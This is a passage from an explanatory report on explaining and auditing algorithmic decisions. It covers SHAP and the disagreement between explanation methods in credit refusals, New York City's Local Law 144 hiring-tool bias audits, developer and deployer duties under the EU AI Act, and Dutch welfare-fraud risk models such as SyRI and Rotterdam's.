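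Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the total satisfies four conditions:

- The contributions add up to the total.
- Interchangeable inputs get equal shares.
- An input that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- If two games are added together, each player's shares add up as well.

Shapley values are unique only after someone chooses what replaces an "absent" input. To treat an applicant's income as absent, for example, the software can draw replacement incomes at random from everyone in the reference group, or only from people whose other data resemble the applicant's. The two choices generally give different values when inputs are correlated, as income and debts often are. Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method".

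Calculating Shapley values exactly can also be impractical, because the number of input combinations doubles with each extra input and passes a million at 20 inputs. A fast exact method exists for models built from decision trees. For most other models, the software tries a random sample of combinations, so the explanation depends partly on chance.

### The disagreement problem

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often explanation methods conflict and what data scientists do about it. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a refused loan where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

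The interviewees cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the result. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures of agreement. They then compared LIME, SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. The models were trained on records of 4,937 criminal defendants (seven features each), records of 1,000 German loan applicants (twenty features each), news articles, and photographs.

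For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave rankings that tended to run in opposite directions for some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more about the loan applicants. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical rankings), but the correlation between two of the gradient methods was 0.001.

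Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. Participants most often chose an explanation because its method had better theory behind it or was newer (33%), or because it fitted their intuition (32%). Relying on intuition is risky, because an explanation that exposes a fault in a model may well look strange.

The study also reports that 86% of responses about everyday work described arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements, but that figure comes from only 14 people. Seven had personal rules, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model.

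Sarpong and Commey object that much of this is not real disagreement, because LIME and SHAP measure different things and shouldn't be expected to always match. They would count a disagreement as real only if both methods explained the same output, used the same baseline, treated absent inputs the same way, and still differed by more than sampling error. This is a fair defence of the methods, but it doesn't help a refused applicant, who gets one list of reasons and usually can't tell what the lender measured to produce it.

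### Later findings

More recent studies show that the reasons can change even when the method stays the same. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP repeatedly on the same model and people. The model was confident in refusing one German loan applicant, but the top three reasons SHAP gave for the refusal differed between runs. In one run, they were the amount of credit, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another, they were her savings, her current account and her credit history.

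On a larger credit dataset of 45,000 records, the top reason differed in 43% of pairs of runs for one type of neural network. With the same type of network on two small datasets, the top reason stayed the same about 96% of the time, so the problem depends heavily on the data. Hwang and colleagues recommend running the calculation several times and reporting how much the results vary.

Making the results more stable does not necessarily make them more accurate. Hwang and colleagues found that condensing the reference data into a few typical records greatly reduced the variation between runs, but the top three inputs then often differed from those calculated with the full data. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, warns that methods can also agree closely and all be wrong.

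Explanations can also depend on which model is used, even when the models make the same predictions. Thackshanaramana B (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, made 93,510 comparisons between models that gave the same predictions, across 24 datasets. In 35% of them, the rankings of the inputs by importance differed substantially, mostly when the models were of different types, such as decision trees and linear formulas. In one illustration, two models rate a defendant as high risk, one mainly because of prior convictions and the other mainly because of age. Both explanations can be accurate because the models can reach the same result in different ways. A developer's choice between two equally good models therefore affects the reasons people are given.

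*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that tests of which explanation is most faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model does, conflict too. Suppose a model refuses anyone with a bankruptcy or a missed payment, and an applicant has both, but the lender's explanation mentions only the bankruptcy. A sufficiency test removes everything except the bankruptcy and checks whether the model still refuses her. It does, so the explanation passes. A comprehensiveness test removes only the bankruptcy and checks whether the result changes. The model still refuses her because of the missed payment, so the explanation fails. The comprehensiveness test is more useful to her if she wants to be accepted next time, because it shows that clearing the bankruptcy alone would not be enough.

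Shanklin and colleagues argue that anyone choosing a test should justify it by the explanation's purpose. They applied this approach to a procedure that an American bank had proposed for choosing the reasons in refusal notices. The legal setting supported some of the procedure's choices but left others open.

These problems are harder still for large language models. Sarpong and Commey call attribution for these models largely an open problem, partly because the relevant input could be a word, a sentence or a whole document. The models can also write out their reasons, but that text may not reflect how they reached the decision.

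### When the two sides have opposing interests

Having several valid explanations for one decision does little harm when everyone wants the same thing. A company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer wants doctors to have the most useful explanation, and can try several methods with them. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, contrast this with a bank that has refused someone a loan. The bank knows the applicant may use the explanation to challenge its decision, so it has an incentive to give one that is hard to challenge.

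Bordt and colleagues argue that an explanation can help her only if it is true, but that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision. Even an expert with full access could only choose one of several ways to summarise the model's behaviour. Because the bank chooses the model, the explanation method, the settings and the reference data, it can select a defensible explanation that suits it, and an outsider can't prove that another would have been more correct. The bank can do this without falsifying anything, although explanations can also be made to mislead deliberately.

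Their experiments show how much freedom this gives the bank. With an ordinary model trained on the German loan data, each applicant had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. In an artificial example with two groups of people, changing the reference data from one person's own group to everybody moved almost the entire attribution from one input to another.

Bordt and colleagues also doubt that regulators need these explanations. To check an explanation, an examiner must at least be able to run the model on cases she chooses. With that access, she can ignore the bank's explanations and test directly whether the model treats one group worse than another.

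This is persuasive for an examiner looking for discrimination across thousands of decisions, but less so for one refused applicant, because a test of the whole system won't reveal that her file contains somebody else's debt. Some reasons can also be wrong even when there is no single true one. Under the lender's formula, either income or debts could be defended as the main reason, but age would be false because the formula doesn't use it. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner can check whether an explanation is consistent with the model. The Vienna court made a simple check of this kind when it noticed that CK's excellent score did not fit the refusal.

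Checking whether a model's explanations are made up is difficult without inside access. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) analyses what auditors or groups of users can achieve by pooling the decisions and explanations they receive. When the model has many inputs, they may need an impractically large number of queries to tell.

### Simpler models and fixed procedures

One response is to use only models that people can read directly. Bordt and colleagues expect much of their criticism not to apply to these models, though they knew of no research that had tested them between parties with opposing interests. They also warn that banning complex models may hinder innovation.

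Using a simpler model sometimes reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all. In the experiments by Krishna and colleagues, logistic regression, which is based on a weighted sum of the inputs, matched the neural network's 84% accuracy on the defendants' records. On the German loan data, logistic regression was 74% accurate and the neural network 70%, but the test covered only 200 applicants. A bank with millions of records might gain more from a complex model.

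Even a simple model requires a choice of baseline, as the lender's two-input formula shows. The advantage of a simple model is that anyone with the formula can calculate the contributions for every baseline. But a refused customer may never get the formula, and the Wiesbaden court allowed SCHUFA to keep its own formula secret.

Another response is to fix the explanation procedure in advance, so that a lender can't choose a different one for a particular customer. *ExpProof* (2025) describes a cryptographic way to enforce this. The lender publicly commits to one model and one set of explanation settings while keeping the model secret. Each explanation comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the customer verify, without seeing the model, that the lender calculated the explanation as promised. The proof can't show that the lender chose a reasonable procedure, so someone independent still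 has to review the procedure.

For credit refusals, a regulator could set one baseline for all lenders, such as applicants who were narrowly approved. The choice would be somewhat arbitrary, but it would let people compare explanations from different lenders and prevent each lender from picking the baseline that suited it best.

*GRANITE* (2026) presents a method for finding regions of the data where different explanations agree. A lender could tell applicants in those regions the main reason for its decision without a caveat, and warn the others that their main reason depends on how it is calculated.

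### The record needed to check an explanation

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for researchers who publish attributions. It includes the model, the baseline, how the method handles absent inputs, the amount of sampling, test results and known weaknesses. Their completed example for a credit-risk model takes only one paragraph, including a warning that the method understates the joint effect of income and debt-to-income ratio because the two are correlated.

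The checklist does not ask who made the choices. This matters little for a research paper, which has its authors' names on the first page, but at a bank it may be hard to discover. A record for the lender's refusal could look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Method | Shapley values for the score, before the lender applies the pass mark |
| Version | The versions of the model and the explanation software in use on the day of the refusal |
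| Baseline | The average applicant approved in the previous year, with an income of 45 and 4 debts |
| Settings | What replaces an absent input, how many samples and runs, and the random seed, a number that lets someone repeat the same sampling |
| Who chose them | The head of credit risk, in January, with the reasons for not using the average of all applicants |
| Access | An independent auditor can rerun the calculation on the same data and try other baselines |

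If the model relies on sampling and the lender hasn't recorded the settings, an auditor who reruns the calculation may get a different main reason for the refusal. She can't tell whether the lender misreported the result or the difference arose by chance. If the lender has since replaced the model and kept no copy, she can't repeat the calculation.

Even a perfect match would show only that the lender had applied its own method correctly. To find out how much the main reason depends on the lender's choices, the auditor has to change those choices, so access should include the ability to try other baselines. Bordt and colleagues warn that a thorough examination takes considerable staff and money, even when the examiner can see the code and the training data.

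The lender should tell the applicant which baseline it used and whether another reasonable baseline would change the main reason, but she doesn't need the whole record. In her case, the lender can explain in one sentence that she has twice as many debts as the average applicant and earns 15,000 euros less than the average approved applicant.

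## New York City's published hiring audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers who use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and to publish the results. It doesn't require them to tell rejected candidates why the software gave them low scores, so it is a good test of accountability disclosure without explanation. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023, after two rounds of public comment and two delays.

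### The employer's duties

The law covers tools that use machine learning or similar statistical techniques to score, rank, classify or recommend people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must compare results by sex, by race, and by each combination of the two, but not by age or disability. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, cite research that attributes this omission partly to industry lobbying.

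The employer must post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website before using the tool. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and how each group did. The rules don't require it to name the auditor, the company that built the tool, or the manager who approved it, so a reader can learn that women did worse than men without learning who saw that result and decided to use the tool.

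The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the employer's website is enough, and it need not mention a particular job. Candidates can ask in writing what type of data the tool collects and where the data come from, if that information isn't already on the website. These disclosures are the closest the law comes to requiring an explanation, and they are the same for every candidate.

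The notice has to include instructions for requesting a different selection process. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this as a right to "opt out", but under the city's rules, employers don't have to offer an alternative. Unless another law protects the candidate, for example because she has a disability, the employer can refuse her request, and she can then either let the tool assess her or not apply.

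### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects people, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who go forward. Then:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Gerchick and colleagues give an example with 100 men and 100 women. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. This is the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb by which American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group.

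Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require employers to act on audit results. The city's rules illustrate an audit with an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which white applicants get a ratio of 0.58 and Asian women get 0.33. An employer could publish those figures and keep using the tool. Discrimination law still applies, but a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, enforces it.

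A single selection can change a small group's ratio considerably. In another of the city's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women and 215 of 412 white men, which gives the women a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more woman would have raised it to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, but the summary must still include the group's numbers and the reason for the omission.

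Many tools give scores and leave the employer to choose a cutoff. For these tools, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median instead of the selection rate. This can miss a disparity in who gets selected. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of them are men, then 18% of men and 2% of women get interviews, a ratio of 0.11. Gerchick and colleagues count this kind of mismatch between the metric and how employers use the tools among the audits' main faults.

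### Employer and vendor

Most employers lease their hiring tools from a vendor, which trains and maintains the model, but the law puts every duty on the employer. The city states in its published FAQ that the vendor is not responsible for an audit of its tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) explains that the city has power over employers in its territory but not over developers based elsewhere.

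In practice, the vendor may arrange the audit. In one of the city's examples, an employer asks its vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives an auditor data from several employers. The auditor can't have helped build or use the tool, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial stake in either. But the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection doesn't approve auditors, and the company that needs a good result can choose the auditor.

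Wright and colleagues add that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the vendor's training data or the workings of the model. An employer can therefore learn from an audit that a tool has a ratio of 0.6 but be unable to find the cause. The employer can stop using the tool or complain to the vendor, but this law does not require the vendor to reply.

The employer also decides whether the law applies to its use of a tool. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Suppose two employers lease the same tool. One gives its score 60% of the weight and an interview 40%, and the other does the reverse. Only the first needs an audit. A candidate can't see the weights, and the rules don't require the employer to record why it thinks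 it is exempt.

### Pooled data

An audit can combine data from several employers that use the same tool, and the combined figures can hide what happens at each of them. Suppose employers A and B each have 100 male and 100 female applicants:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio of the less selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.4 (women) |
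| Employer B | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.25 (men) |
| Pooled | 60 of 200 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 1.0 |

The pooled audit shows perfect equality, even though neither employer is close to parity. A woman who looks up employer A's audit before applying would find it reassuring.

The rules allow both employers to rely on this audit. An employer may use pooled data if it has given the auditor the data from its own use of the tool, or if it has never used the tool before. The employers don't have to be hiring for similar jobs, so A could be recruiting warehouse staff and B nurses. An employer with three years of its own data, enough for a sound audit, may still choose the pooled version. The summary must say where the data came from, so a careful reader may discover that A's figures are mixed with other companies' figures, but she can't separate them out.

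Pooling employers' data can also make an unbiased tool look biased. Suppose employer C selects half of its applicants and employer D selects a tenth, each at the same rate for men and women. If C has 80 male and 20 female applicants and D has 20 male and 80 female, the pooled data show 42 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women selected, a ratio of 0.43. The gap arises because most of the men applied to C, which selects a larger share of its applicants.

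The city had a reason to allow pooling, since a small employer might hire ten people a year and an auditor couldn't tell much about a tool from ten decisions. That justifies pooled figures for employers with little data, but it doesn't explain why a large employer may publish them instead of its own results.

### Why silence doesn't prove a breach

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits and notices as if they were looking for jobs. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

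The study can't establish how many of the 95% of employers that published no audit were breaking the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool, or may have rightly decided that theirs fell outside the rules. Where a notice was missing, the employer may have emailed it to candidates, which the law allows. Other employers may never have heard of the law, or may have commissioned an audit and then decided that publishing it was too risky. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from outside, so they can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

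Publishing a poor audit can be risky because it could give plaintiffs evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. The highest fine for a repeated violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year, and a lawsuit can cost far more. An employer with a poor audit might reasonably prefer to risk the fine.

This also makes the published results hard to interpret. The students found 13 different audit reports containing 386 impact ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. Most hiring tools may be fair by this measure, but selective publication could produce a similar pattern. If 100 employers commissioned audits, 40 got a ratio below 0.8, and 35 of those didn't publish, the public would see 65 audits, 92% of them with ratios of at least 0.8. Wright and colleagues think employers' freedom to decide whether the law covers them may explain the high ratios.

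### The 116 published audits

Gerchick and colleagues, from the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities, tried to collect every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published by early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. The work took six people hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers and auditors had overwritten old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. One report disappeared from its website before the team had saved a proper copy.

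The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Like the students' count, this large gap doesn't measure breaches, because not all such software scores people and some of these companies may not hire in New York.

The team concluded that the audits were inadequate as evaluations of bias. The main problems included the metrics, the unclear pooling, and missing data. Many applicants don't state their sex or race, so auditors leave them out of the ratios, and the city prohibits using software to guess the missing details.

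Missing demographic data can change an audit's result substantially. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and rejects another 20 applicants of unknown sex, the published ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.80, because it leaves out those 20. If all 20 were women, the true selection rate for women would be 40 out of 120, and the ratio would fall to 0.67. If all 20 were men, it would rise to 0.96. Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data in the real audits and found that the tools could often be in violation of the four-fifths rule, but did not show that they were, because the missing applicants' demographics are unknown.

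Gerchick and colleagues also criticise the use of test data. An employer without enough real data may have its tool audited on data from another source. DCWP has set no standards for such data, and the summary only has to explain why the auditor used it and where it came from. Such an audit may reveal little about the employer's actual applicants.

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws. A central archive and a standard format would cost little and would have prevented most of the team's difficulties. But they would not fix the problems with the impact ratios, and the archive would still lack any audits that employers did not submit.

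### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP covering the two years from July 2023 and called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The State Comptroller's staff later reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting.

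The 17 were potential violations, not proven ones, and a company could have more than one. The sample was favourable because the 32 companies came from ACLU and Cornell University lists of companies with published audits, so all of them had at least tried to comply. The review can't show what companies without published audits were doing. Even in this sample, it shows that publication accomplished little while the city agency checking the audits missed most of the potential violations.

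DCWP had a written procedure for such reviews and could consult the city's technology office, but according to the Comptroller, it did not follow the procedure or consult the office. It relied mainly on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

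Even if the helpline worked, the employers that disclose least would be the hardest to complain about. On its page about the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, DCWP invites people to report employers that skipped the audit, the summary or the notice. The city also asks complainants for the name and type of the tool. But a candidate who never received a notice has no obvious way of knowing that there was a tool, let alone what it was called.

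In June 2025, then commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the City Council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Mayuga added that the agency had not had a significant number of complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach".

In its reply to the Comptroller, DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because anyone looking for violations can learn little from an employer that publishes nothing. DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, stronger reviews of audits, and demonstrations of the tools where needed. It declined the steps most likely to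 reach employers that publish nothing: researching why there were so few complaints, setting up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, and fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

### Changes in 2026

DCWP has since become more aggressive under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note to the law firm's clients, reports that the agency has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of its priorities. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, an October report on a City Council hearing, says Levine's strategy emphasises enforcing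 existing laws.

The duties under Local Law 144 appear unchanged. In August, DCWP's page on the law still linked to the original rule and said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but doesn't change private employers' duties. A bill from May 2026 would create an office of AI oversight within DCWP to handle complaints about AI under consumer protection law. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026) lists the bill as in committee.

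More staff would help DCWP check existing audits, but to identify missing ones it would have to ask employers which tools they use and how much weight they give those tools. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller, however, concluded that the agency had this power and rarely used it.

### Developer and deployer under the EU AI Act

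The EU's AI Act treats software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk and places duties on both its developer and its deployer. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, call this division of duties a central innovation of the Act and think it reflects real differences in access, expertise and control.

Article 11 and Annex IV require the developer to prepare technical documentation before putting the system on the market. This documentation covers the main design choices, the origin of the training data, and tests for accuracy and potentially discriminatory effects. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports, so the documentation contains the names that New York's summaries can omit. The developer must also design the system so that a person can oversee it, and write instructions for the deployer that cover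 the system's purpose, its accuracy and where it may fail.

The employer, as deployer, must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. It must monitor the system, keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and tell candidates that it is using the system on them. A rejected candidate may also have a right to an individual explanation under Article 86, which may one day help people refused credit too. An employer that substantially modifies the tool or sells it under its own name takes on the developer's duties.

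None of this applies yet, because the postponement of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 covers hiring tools as well as credit scoring.

| | New York City | EU AI Act, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether a tool is covered | The employer, without having to record its reasons | The developer, which must document any claim that its tool is exempt |
| Who tests for bias | An independent auditor | The developer |
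| Who sees the results | The public, in summary | Authorities that ask for the documentation, and deployers through the instructions |
| Who arranges human oversight | Nobody has to | The developer designs it and the deployer staffs it |
| Who informs candidates | The employer | The deployer |

The EU rules should produce much better records, because the company that built the tool has to keep them. But the developer of a hiring tool normally assesses its own compliance, and outsiders can't read the full documentation. New York's audits contain little detail, but an outsider carries them out and anyone can criticise them, as Gerchick and colleagues did. If an EU authority never asks for the documentation, the public there would know less about these tools than New Yorkers do.

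### Transparency as answerability

Dividing duties between two organisations can leave a question that neither can answer alone. Brännström and colleagues therefore propose to stop treating transparency as a property of a system. In their account, a system is transparent to someone to the degree that it can answer the questions that person legitimately needs answered. They describe each role, such as candidate, recruiter or appeals assessor, by three things:

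- the questions that the role's rights and duties give it reason to ask
- what it knows about how the system works, for example from documentation
- which actual records it can see, such as scores and logs.

Knowing how a system works can be enough to answer questions about its design, but answering a question about one candidate also requires records. Brännström and colleagues compare knowledge of how a system works to a manual in a drawer, and access to records to a wall of live gauges.

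They tested the idea on a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and gives the recruiter a ranked list. Software scores most candidates, and human evaluators score the rest. The documentation explains how the tool chooses between software and human scoring, but the list doesn't show the recruiter which kind each candidate received. This matters because the human evaluators take earlier answers into account when they score later ones, while the software scores each answer separately, so two candidates with the same total may have earned it in different ways.

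Seeing only part of a system can also mislead people. Suppose a recruiter can see six scores and a total, but a seventh, undocumented factor also affects the total. She may think the six scores explain the total, even though the hidden factor could have outweighed them all. Brännström and colleagues prove a formal version of this point, and their method discards any conclusion that an undescribed path could overturn.

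The study is most useful on what happens after the tool leaves the developer. The municipality could use the same tool in three ways:

1. The tool only removes people who lack a mandatory qualification, and staff assess everyone else.
2. The tool's ranking replaces the scores that the recruiter and hiring manager used to give before their selection meeting. Staff still discuss every candidate who meets the mandatory requirements, but they no longer arrive with their own opinions, and accepting the ranking takes less effort than questioning it.
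3. The tool applies a cutoff, and nobody at the municipality looks at the candidates below it.

The model and any bias statistic the developer has calculated from its scores are the same in all three arrangements, but the consequences for a low-ranked candidate are very different. New York's law would clearly cover the third arrangement. In the second, the employer would have to decide whether the ranking counted for more than any other factor at the meeting. The developer can't determine this in advance because it doesn't control the meeting.

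Other parts of the hiring process were sometimes more obscure than the tool. Before its introduction, the recruiter and hiring manager scored candidates from 1 to 4 without structured notes, and nobody formally recorded the reasons for the shortlist. An appeals assessor could not have reconstructed those decisions, even with the municipality's full cooperation. The tool at least produces a score for every answer.

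In their proposal, Brännström and colleagues set aside whether people would understand the answers. They based the list of legitimate questions on interviews and professional responsibilities in one municipality, so every other case needs its own list. A developer that drew up the list could leave out awkward questions. A system's ability to answer a question also doesn't oblige anyone to provide the answer.

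Still, the approach is a better test of New York's audits than checking whether an employer has posted one. A woman applying to employer A has good reason to ask how women do when A uses this tool. She can't learn this from the pooled ratio of 1.0. She could learn it from A's own figures, which A had to give the auditor before it could rely on the pooled audit. If a rule made A publish those figures beside the pooled ones, she could see that the tool had selected 20 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men.

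## Welfare fraud models in the Netherlands

Dutch authorities have used several models to decide whom to investigate for benefit fraud. A jobseeker who distrusts an employer's software can apply elsewhere, but people who need welfare can't choose another government. One of the models was kept secret even from the court that reviewed it, while the city that used another gave journalists the model itself.

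From 2013, the Dutch tax authorities used a self-learning model to find childcare benefit applications that were likely to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch nationality, and that the civil servants using it could not see which information had produced a score. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. According to Busuioc and colleagues, officials reportedly defended decisions "because the algorithm said so". The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, sometimes over a missing signature, and demanded immediate repayment of large sums. The cabinet resigned in 2021 over what became known as the childcare benefits scandal. The model was one cause of the scandal, along with harsh rules and ruthless debt collection.

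### SyRI's secret risk model

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie (risk indication system), let Dutch public bodies combine their files to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including employment, tax, property and housing data. The system gave points for each "risk indicator" it found, and a total above a preset cutoff counted as a potential hit. After a human check, the social affairs minister could send the bodies involved a risk report, which marked the person as worth investigating.

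Civil rights groups, two authors and a trade union federation challenged SyRI in court. The state refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that citizens could then adjust their behaviour. It also withheld them from the judges, but told the court that SyRI was a "simple decision tree" that compared existing facts, and that inspectors had validated it. The claimants believed that the state was mining data on a large scale with self-learning software. The Hague District Court (2020) found that it could not check the state's description because the state had provided no objective information for doing so.

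The court accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that fighting it could justify intruding on private life. It did not find that SyRI discriminated. But the state had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the system would associate fraud with poverty or a migrant background. Without the indicators, the court could not tell whether the safeguards dealt with that risk.

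The people concerned could not easily defend themselves either. The law did not require anyone to tell them about a risk report, which could stay on file for two years. They could see the register of reports only if they asked.

The court held that the law breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and declared that it had no binding effect. It objected that the model was not open to scrutiny and that no legal safeguard made up for this, but it did not require the state to publish every indicator. No independent body reviewed projects beforehand, and the steering group that advised on them consisted of organisations with an interest in catching fraud. An independent reviewer with full access and a duty of secrecy might have satisfied the court.

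### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

Rotterdam has about 30,000 welfare recipients. From 2017 to 2021 the city scored them with a model that the consultancy Accenture helped build, and each year it investigated roughly the 1,000 people with the highest scores.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years obtaining the model and published its findings with the magazine WIRED in March 2023. Of the dozens of cities it had contacted, only Rotterdam handed over both the code and the trained model. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts summarising them instead. It had accidentally included the real records, without names, in the file behind the charts.

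The model's 315 inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' opinions, some of them about a person's appearance. It combined 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions and built to correct the errors of the trees before it. A single tree is easy to follow, but reading all 500 doesn't reveal why a particular person scored 0.6. The journalists therefore had to run experiments, even though they had the whole model.

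The test for gender used two copies of the training records, which covered more than 12,000 people. One copy listed everyone as a man and the other listed everyone as a woman, with the rest of each record unchanged. The model scored both copies, and the test compared how many people in each scored above the high-risk threshold. Any difference had to come from gender. This is like a counterfactual explanation, but for a whole population instead of one applicant.

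The model flagged about 2.2 times as many people when the journalists changed the data so that everyone had poor Dutch as when they changed it so that everyone had good Dutch. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to get a high-risk score. The model flagged more than five times as many people when everyone was listed as a migrant mother as when everyone was listed as a single Dutch man.

The journalists also compared the real groups in the data, which can give a very different result from changing a single characteristic. Parents appeared in the high-risk group about 1.7 times as often as expected from their share of the data. When the journalists changed only parenthood and gave everyone one child, the factor fell to 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from other characteristics that parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship.

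Age influenced the score more than any other input, and younger people received higher scores, which marked them as more suspicious. But the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative dataset of the same size would have had about 880, so the model had learned little about this group.

The model was also not very accurate. The city's own evaluation found it 50% better than choosing people at random. Random checks found some irregularity, including honest mistakes, in about 21% of recipients. If the 50% refers to the share of investigations that find an irregularity, the model would have raised that share to about 32%.

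These experiments can't show that the model was unfair to women or parents, because an accurate model would also give higher scores to a group with more irregularities. To find out whether it was unfair, the journalists needed to know which people in the data had broken the rules, but Rotterdam withheld this for privacy reasons. The city accepted their overall findings. Outsiders could test the model only after it was no longer in use, since the city said it had suspended it in 2021 after its own checks found bias that it could not remove.

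### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 and tried to learn from these failures. The model was meant to take over caseworkers' initial screening of new welfare applications and flag those worth investigating. When reporters asked for the code and documents in early 2023, the city sent everything at once and invited them to a meeting, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

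Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine. This type of model adds up a separate contribution from each input, so a data scientist can plot how the score changes with, say, the number of addresses on file. It needs no second model to explain its scores. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including earlier benefits and total assets. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, gave the number of inputs and presented the city's analysis of bias as an advantage of the new approach.

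The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations and first tried it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. In that test, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality 30% more often than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one.

Whether these figures make a model unfair depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports published percentages for the original model that work out as follows:

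| For every 1,000 applicants in each group | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Chance of a flag for someone with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

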